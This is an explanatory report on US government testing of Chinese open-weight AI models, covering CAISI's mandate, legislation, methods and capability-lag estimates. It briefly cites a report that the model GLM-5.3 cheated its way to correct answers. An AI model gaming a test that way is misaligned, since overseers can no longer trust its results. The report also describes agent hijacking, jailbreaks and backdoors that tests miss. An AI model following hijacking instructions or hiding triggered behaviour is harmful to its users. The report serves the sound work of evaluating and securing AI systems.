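# Government testing of rival nations' AI models

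## What does it mean for a government to test a rival country's AI models?

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had run DeepSeek's models and several American ones through the same tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Chinese models performed worse, and their weak security and censored answers might put developers, consumers and US national security at risk.

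CAISI is a national AI institute, a government body that measures what advanced AI systems can do and where they fail. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change was probably due to an executive order that renames AI "super intelligence" in federal use, which Dinner describes in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). All of its published evaluations of Chinese models date from its time as CAISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*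 (2026).

The official task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives CAISI two different jobs. The first is to make voluntary agreements with private developers and test their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The second is to assess how capable "adversary" systems are, how widely people use them, and whether they contain security holes, backdoors or foreign influence. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan spelled out this second job, which needs different methods because the developers have no agreement with CAISI.

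### Testing with the developer's help

The leading American models are mostly closed. The parameters of a closed model, the billions of numbers it learns in training and from which it computes its answers, stay with the developer, and outsiders reach the model only through a service the developer controls. With an open-weight model ("weights" is another word for parameters), anyone can download the numbers, run them on their own machines and change them. In its cyber tests, which go back to 2023, UK AISI has consistently found closed models to be the most capable, as it reports in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

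Developers of closed models voluntarily give the institutes access to them, often before release. The American and British institutes were already running joint pre-deployment tests when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, as NIST's list of past announcements shows. More recently, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group overseen by CAISI, took on evaluating upcoming models. It draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among other agencies, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

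A cooperating developer can also give testers access to parts of the system that customers cannot reach. Safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests, come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are tendencies to refuse that the developer trains into the model's parameters. System-level safeguards, such as a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones, run alongside the model on the provider's computers. A tester who wants to know how much a model could help a hacker needs the refusals disabled, and only the provider of a closed model can turn off its system-level safeguards.

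American developers have evidently cooperated with CAISI's testing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the capabilities of three American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had released that model only to trusted cyber defenders. An outsider would have needed Anthropic's consent to run that test.

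A developer that gives access voluntarily can also withhold it. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, analyze the data and share it with the public.

### Testing without it

CAISI has no agreements with Chinese developers, gets no early copies of their models and has nobody at the companies to ask about them. It can test these models in depth only because the leading developers publish the weights.

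The GLM-5.2 assessment describes the procedure in the most detail. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai's service or to any other company that hosts the model.

CAISI then had to work out some details that a cooperating developer could have told it. For example, a model takes less computing power to run if its parameters are rounded to fewer digits, and CAISI tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It followed Z.ai's published recommendations for most other settings. Such details can affect the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics questions, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

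To check its setup, CAISI reran two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) and reproduced the scores Z.ai had published. One benchmark covers graduate-level science and the other competition mathematics, and both consist of questions with definite answers. The match is therefore good evidence that the model was answering questions as well as it could in CAISI's setup. It is weaker evidence about the tests in which the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI could not make this comparison there.

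When a tester holds a model's weights, no provider can close the account, swap the model between runs, or read the test questions as they arrive. Keeping the questions from the provider matters for held-out benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that testers keep private so that no model can have trained on them. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a private software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had built, and because it ran the model itself, DeepSeek never saw the tasks. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' services, so it has to trust them with the questions. Testing a rival's open model is closer to the car crash test than domestic AI testing is, in that the government takes the product as any member of the public would get it and needs nobody's permission.

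Downloaded weights are only part of the product, though. They don't include any filters the developer runs on its own service, and a tester can't learn from them what that service does with its users' data. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted versions may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Its findings on those subjects therefore apply to a firm that runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but only loosely to someone using Z.ai's app.

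The same caution applies to comparisons. In the safeguard tests, the closed American models ran with their system-level protections on, as the public gets them, while the Chinese models ran with none added, as a firm hosting them itself would get them. This reasonably reflects what each kind of user faces, but it doesn't show how Z.ai's filters compare with OpenAI's, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's.

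The tests have two further limits. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals by retraining or editing it, and CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so its figures are a minimum for how easily people can misuse the model. Testers also can't read weights the way they can read source code, so a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, could go undetected through any number of tests that don't include the trigger.

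Instead of downloading a model, a tester can query it through a service. The tester then sees what an ordinary user sees, including the effects of any filters. But the tester usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, or confirm which version of the model answered.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows some of the limits of testing a hosted model. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported on 23 July, so they presumably tested a hosted copy. They ran only some of their cyber tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates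 for the other models.

A closed Chinese model would leave a government in this position permanently, because the developer would not release the weights. The developer would receive every private test question, and it could block a user it recognized as a US agency or serve that user something different. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, much of CAISI's current work would become impossible.

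If a model is tested before release, the developer can still add a safeguard or postpone the launch. But by the time CAISI has results on a Chinese open-weight model, people have usually downloaded it, and nobody can recall the copies. The findings can only help others decide what to do, including companies choosing a model, agencies writing purchasing rules, and defenders who want to know what attackers now have.

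### What the tests look for

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models look for three kinds of thing, and a government has a different reason to care about each.

Capability is how well a model performs tasks such as repairing software, solving mathematics problems or breaking into a computer. A score means little on its own because it depends on how the tester sets up the run. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, tools and the amount of text it lets a model process. Testers therefore run reference models, usually American, alongside the rival's. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation used three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The government can then estimate how far ahead its own industry is. The cyber tests also help it estimate what hacking abilities criminals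 can get by downloading the rival's model, if they have enough computing power to run it.

Different security flaws harm different people. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of doing its user's task. The victim is the user, who may be a company or a government office. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, so the harm falls on third parties.

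Political bias, in these evaluations, means agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). To evaluate the model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI asked it questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and measured what share of CCP talking points its answers agreed with. The worry is that a developer who builds a product on an open-weight model inherits its slant, perhaps without knowing it, and passes it on to customers who don't know which model they are talking to. Political bias is also the hardest of the three to measure neutrally. Testers can check whether a program works by running it, but to measure bias someone has to draw up a list of talking points, and in this case that person works for a rival government.

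How much this matters depends on how many people use the models, so CAISI also measured adoption in its first two evaluations, mainly by counting downloads.

### The developers and the evaluations so far

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek's R1 model set off a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models from January 2025, according to NIST. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai makes the GLM series. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. CAISI has not devoted an evaluation to Qwen, though it tested one Qwen model for censorship alongside Kimi K2 Thinking.

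By early December 2026 CAISI had published six evaluations of Chinese models:

- 30 September 2025, DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST describes a broad comparison over 19 benchmarks, covering capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, CCP narratives and adoption.
- 12 December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested capability in four fields and censorship in four languages, and counted downloads.
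- 1 May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI measured capability on nine benchmarks, two of them held-out, and compared costs with an American model.
- 17 July 2026, GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) covered general and cyber capability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse.
- 23 July 2026, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI jointly ran a preliminary test of cyber capability, and noted whether the model's safeguards got in the way.
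- 17 September 2026, GLM-5.3. The subject was again cyber capability, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August.

The scope of these evaluations has shifted over the year. Both evaluations from 2025 tested for political bias, but neither of the full-length evaluations from 2026 did. The two most recent evaluations deal with cyber capability.

The series may also have stalled. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model in the world. A month after the promised release, NIST's news list showed no evaluation of it. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research,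 and that Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports. The September assessment of GLM-5.3 is hard to reconcile with that account. The centre may have stopped publishing tests of American models first and tests of Chinese models later.

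## Who ordered these tests, and what must they cover?

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, gave the first order to test foreign AI on 3 June 2025. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 (House Science Committee, 2026, background paper for a hearing). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI and gave it six tasks. A month later, the White House repeated and extended the part about foreign AI in its AI Action Plan. Congress has apparently passed no law requiring the tests, so they depend on what the current administration wants.

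### The renaming of June 2025

Three of Lutnick's six tasks, including the voluntary testing agreements with developers, would have suited the old institute. Two others concerned foreign AI. The Commerce Department told CAISI to assess how capable US and "adversary" systems are, how widely people adopt foreign ones, and the state of international competition. It also told CAISI to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. Lutnick named no country and did not ask CAISI to publish its findings.

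CAISI's remaining task was to defend American companies abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure "US dominance of international AI standards". It therefore has instructions to promote one of the industries whose products it compares, while a testing laboratory normally has no stake in which product sells better. CAISI's measurements may still be right, but readers have a reason to check how it chose its tests and reference models.

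Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The task list partly supports both views. CAISI kept testing American models for dangerous capabilities, but it has also published six evaluations of Chinese models, while the old institute had published none.

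### Two instructions in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race with other countries for "global dominance" in AI. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The first and third include instructions to test rivals' models, but for different purposes.

The instruction about censorship is in the innovation pillar, in a section on free speech and American values. CAISI is to study China's frontier models (the most advanced ones) for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's "talking points", and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The two items above it are about American institutions. One directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The other would limit government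 purchases of language models to developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". The White House evidently saw Chinese censorship as part of a broader problem with politically slanted AI.

There was probably a commercial motive too. The next section of the plan argues that open-weight models could become global standards, and that America therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values". Evidence that Chinese models repeat party positions would give developers in other countries a reason to choose American ones.

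The censorship instruction fits poorly with the instructions around it. NIST was to stop discussing misinformation in its general guidance, while CAISI, an office inside NIST, was to judge whether Chinese models spread it. (CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation counted "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives.) The free-speech section also gives CAISI no matching task for American models, leaving their political slant to the purchasing rules.

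The White House put the security instruction in the diplomacy and security pillar. It repeated Lutnick's two tasks almost word for word, told CAISI to work with the national security agencies, and located the danger in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy. In this instruction, it referred to "adversaries" without naming China and did not mention publication. To protect businesses such as power companies and banks, the government wants to know what risks they take on when they build on a foreign model.

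The same section gives a reason for testing American and foreign models side by side. Since American models lead, the White House expected their risks to preview what adversaries would soon have. On this view, tests of American models give early warning, and tests of Chinese models show when the danger has arrived. The gap between the two then matters for defense as well as prestige, because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

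An item in the innovation pillar also has CAISI work with the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and the White House science office to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The published evaluations may therefore be only part of CAISI's work on Chinese AI.

Neither instruction sets a deadline, a number of evaluations or a list of developers, so CAISI has wide discretion. Its first evaluation, of DeepSeek, covered most of what the White House had asked for. Both Lutnick and the White House had named backdoors, but NIST's summary has no finding on them, perhaps because testers have no dependable way to find them. The summary also includes a finding on cost, which neither had mentioned. CAISI left political bias out of its full-length evaluations in 2026, which the instructions also allowed.

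### The legal footing

NIST says the Action Plan "directs" CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, but the White House listed both instructions under a softer heading, "Recommended Policy Actions". On the day the plan was published, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. The agency had already acted on adversaries' models, since Lutnick had assigned the testing in June. CAISI's staff must follow the Secretary's instructions, but Lutnick or a successor can withdraw them at any time.

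CAISI has no power over companies either. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its evaluations could prompt other agencies to do so. This matters less for testing Chinese models than American ones, since nobody needs legal powers to download published weights. Congress has not passed a law that requires CAISI to test any particular model or publish the results, so the work may not continue. Members of Congress can still ask why reports have stopped appearing, and they began doing so in August 2026.

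In a June 2026 executive order, the White House asked for early access to AI models for oversight, FedScoop reported. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", describes a voluntary framework with access up to 30 days before release. A voluntary scheme can cover a Chinese model only if the developer offers it, and CAISI has no agreement with any Chinese developer. The order therefore probably adds nothing to the testing of Chinese models, though it matters for American ones.

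### Bills that would write the mission into law

The bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from California Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026. The committee reported a vote of 29 to 0.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee, would establish the office by law within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would have to evaluate AI systems from developers in the United States and in "foreign adversary" countries, and compare the two sides' progress on key capabilities. The bill takes its list of adversaries from an existing defense procurement law, which names China, Russia,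 Iran and North Korea. Companies in those countries could not sign testing agreements with the center, so it would continue to test their models without their help.

The bill omits the Action Plan's instruction on censorship. It mentions neither the Chinese Communist Party nor political bias, and its closest provision is a duty to assess "malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the center would have to measure Chinese models' capabilities but could choose whether to test them for party talking points. That is close to what CAISI has done since the start of 2026.

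Publication would also stay optional, but the Commerce Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report comparing American and adversary systems. The center could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent. This limit would presumably not apply to what the center learns by running weights it has downloaded, so the public might hear more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

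The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice CAISI's present budget, and would expire after five years. It would give the center no regulatory powers. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* records that the committee adopted amendments by voice vote, including one each from Democrats Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee. The version that went to the full House therefore differs somewhat from this text.

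Other proposals would define the mission differently. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much larger draft in early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have CAISI evaluate the systems of a "foreign competitor" and the security flaws that come with adopting them. CAISI would also have to evaluate the competitor's own adoption of AI, which would mean measuring how much China uses AI. So far, CAISI has measured how much the world uses Chinese AI. FedScoop put the proposed budget at $100 million a year for three years, ten times what CAISI gets now.

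Two Republican and two Democratic senators had taken another approach in February. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) gives CAISI the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. Its list of seventeen functions does not include testing adversaries' models, and it mentions foreign adversaries only as possible attackers of AI systems. Congress would not be asking CAISI to test Chinese models, but CAISI probably still could, because one function is to assess AI systems using publicly available information.

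None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee when its sponsors introduced it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan also introduced a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats then take over the majority. Someone would have to reintroduce H.R. 9363, but the change of majority need not end its chances, since no committee member voted against it.

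The annual defense authorization act offers a faster route, because Congress often attaches unrelated measures to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027 by mid-October. A later text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. None of the section headings in its title on research and testing mentions CAISI. A provision could still appear elsewhere in the bill, which has nine divisions, including one for "Other Matters".

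### A risk assessment within 72 hours

The White House gave CAISI no deadline, and H.R. 9363 doesn't set one either. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Remler led AI policy in a State Department office before joining CNAS.

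The proposal grew out of frustration with CAISI's record. When Remler wrote in June 2026, the department had published three assessments, weeks or months after the models came out and some time after the technical analysis was complete. Remler counted seven Chinese developers whose systems mattered for US national security. Four Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba, released new models in the weeks around the Lunar New Year of 2026, but CAISI published no evaluation of a Chinese model between 12 December 2025 and 1 May 2026.

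CAISI took much longer than this target to assess GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, then published it on 17 July. Even if CAISI had published immediately, it would have taken about seven times as long as Remler would allow. Of the next two evaluations, the one of Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model's release, but UK AISI and CAISI ran only part of their cyber tests. The one of GLM-5.3 came out 34 days after Z.ai announced the model.

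CAISI could publish sooner without testing less. It published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it, and that delay didn't improve the measurements, though the time may have been spent on review. H.R. 9363 might make review harder to shorten because it would require the center to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications where practicable.

The 22 days of testing would be harder to shorten. CAISI needed them to set up the model, check the setup and run four sets of tests. A three-day limit would force it to drop most of this work or run the tests with fewer checks. Mistakes matter because a government that publishes a wrong finding about a rival's product will have trouble convincing anyone of its next finding.

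Remler has a partial answer to this. *Red Lines* argues that the government should focus more on what a Chinese system can do in absolute terms, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack by itself, and less on how far it trails American models. Testers can answer that kind of question with fewer tests and no reference models. It is also the question that matters most to defenders in the first days after a release, when people are downloading the weights.

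The Kimi K3 report suggests a workable compromise, which is a short first report within about a week and a full evaluation later. The two institutes published their preliminary findings four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. This schedule looks achievable with CAISI's current methods, but keeping to it for all seven developers would be harder for an office with $10 million a year.

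Beyond CAISI's work, Remler's *Red Lines* recommends that the Department of Energy run a classified testing program for Chinese systems and that the Commerce Department report on China's AI industry every six months. Lutnick's list has CAISI lead unclassified evaluations of developers' models, so a classified program would cover what CAISI's public work cannot.

### Britain's remit

UK AISI has a different kind of mandate, which names no country. It chooses models by their capability and the risk they pose. It tests Chinese models because they are among the most capable open-weight models, and a French or American open-weight model with the same abilities would also qualify. Its study of cyber skills therefore measures how far open-weight models are behind the frontier, whereas CAISI would measure how far China is behind the United States.

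The two mandates can lead to the same test, as the joint work on Kimi K3 shows, but they differ in what else each institute has to measure. UK AISI's risk-based remit gives it good reason to test whether a model helps hackers, but much less reason to count downloads of Chinese models or check their answers against a list of party talking points, both of which CAISI has done on instructions from Washington.

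## How is a rival's capability measured, and how large is the gap?

In 2026 CAISI began expressing the gap between Chinese and American models in months. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI and DeepSeek had largely chosen different tasks, and the choice of tasks can affect the measured gap more than the statistical analysis does.

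### Running the tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The science and mathematics benchmarks are mostly exam questions with definite answers, while the software and cyber ones are closer to real work. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests the new version passes.

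On these tasks, the model works as an agent. A program runs the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A better program can raise the score, so CAISI tests every model with the same simple one, which comes with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

CAISI also gives each model the same limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An agent rereads much of its own transcript at every step, so raw counts grow quickly, and CAISI weights them. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23 percent, and total input, including everything the model rereads, counts at 2 percent. If a model writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 500,000 unique ones and reads 10 million in total, it has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens. This is slightly over the limit for a task in SWE-Bench Verified (500,000) and about half the limit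 for one in PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond (1 million).

CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As with GLM-5.2, the check covered exam questions but not agent tasks.

### From solved tasks to one score

CAISI estimates models' capability with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which comes from psychological testing. IRT estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, AI models take the place of the students. CAISI uses this method instead of averaging percentage scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty and not every model has a score on every one.

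CAISI chose the simplest form, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. In general, a model's odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, so one number per model is enough to compare them.

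For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting each domain equally. The models did not all need to take the same tests, because scoring 60 percent on hard tasks implies a higher ability than scoring 60 percent on easy ones. CAISI can therefore put older models, which took earlier benchmarks, on the same scale as new ones.

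CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 would have odds of 14 to 1 and succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

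The difference is much smaller on eight of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table. (On the ninth, a mathematics test, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly, so its odds can't be calculated.) On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 4.5 times as high. A somewhat smaller difference is normal, because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models solve or both fail. But on SWE-Bench Verified the scores were 81 and 74 percent, a factor of only 1.5. The gap probably differs a lot between kinds of work, and a single ability score averages over those differences.

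### From a score to a number of months

To convert a gap in scores into months, CAISI estimates how fast the leading models are improving. Its GLM-5.2 assessment defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, starting with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. The capability lag is the horizontal distance on this chart, measured as the number of months between when American models reached a Chinese model's score and when that Chinese model was released.

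V4 Pro's estimated lag was about eight months, and its closest American match was GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026. If GPT-5 would score about 800, as V4 Pro did, OpenAI gained 460 points in those eight and a half months, or roughly 54 a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change the lag by about two weeks, so the margins of error on individual scores are a minor concern.

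A lag measured this way is the time since American models were as good as V4 Pro. DeepSeek might need more or less time than that to catch up with GPT-5.5. UK AISI gives the same warning about its own estimate, because two American models had made unusually large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026 and nobody knew how soon open-weight models would match them.

### What CAISI found

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation measured performance. NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

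This figure seems to be a ratio, not a difference in percentage points. In a table CAISI published that December, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and V3.1 scored 54.8, so Opus 4 led by 12 points and solved 22 percent more tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent to V3.1's 40.0, which is 84 percent more. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was about one point.

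The same table covers Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, but no higher on Cybench. It outscored GPT-5, then three months old, on one of the two mathematics benchmarks but remained behind it on agent tasks in cybersecurity and software.

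V4 Pro, in spring 2026, was the first of these models for which CAISI gave a lag in months. DeepSeek's own report had put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's results agree with this in places. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond against 91 for Opus 4.6, and 96 or 97 percent on the three mathematics benchmarks. Most of the eight-month lag comes from three other tests:

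| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro's cyber score is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the exercises and used the IRT model to predict its results on the rest.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similarly on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

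CAISI's estimate of China's overall lag was two months shorter for GLM-5.2 than for V4 Pro, but this probably reflects better hacking skills and a different set of tests, and not much general progress. Outside cyber, the two models scored within about two points of each other on every benchmark they shared, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack.

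GLM-5.2 was still far behind the leading models in cyber capability. It earned 21 percent of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders.

### Which Zhipu model led on cyber?

In late 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the committees say NIST had identified "Zhipu's model" as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but they don't name the model. CAISI had said something similar about two models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

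The committees almost certainly meant GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment of that model on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model. The committees' sentence comes right after a reference to an American developer's September report on Zhipu's newest model, which fits the report by Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.2 had ranked first among open-weight models on cyber capability only until July, when CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed it.

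Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 multistage attacks in simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

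The committees concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to stay "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They based this partly on a comparison between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier, in April. Fasano and colleagues liken the two models because both can build complete attacks on their own. But comparisons by Irregular and Epoch AI suggest a longer lag.

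### Why the estimates disagree

UK AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models used two kinds of cyber test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty.

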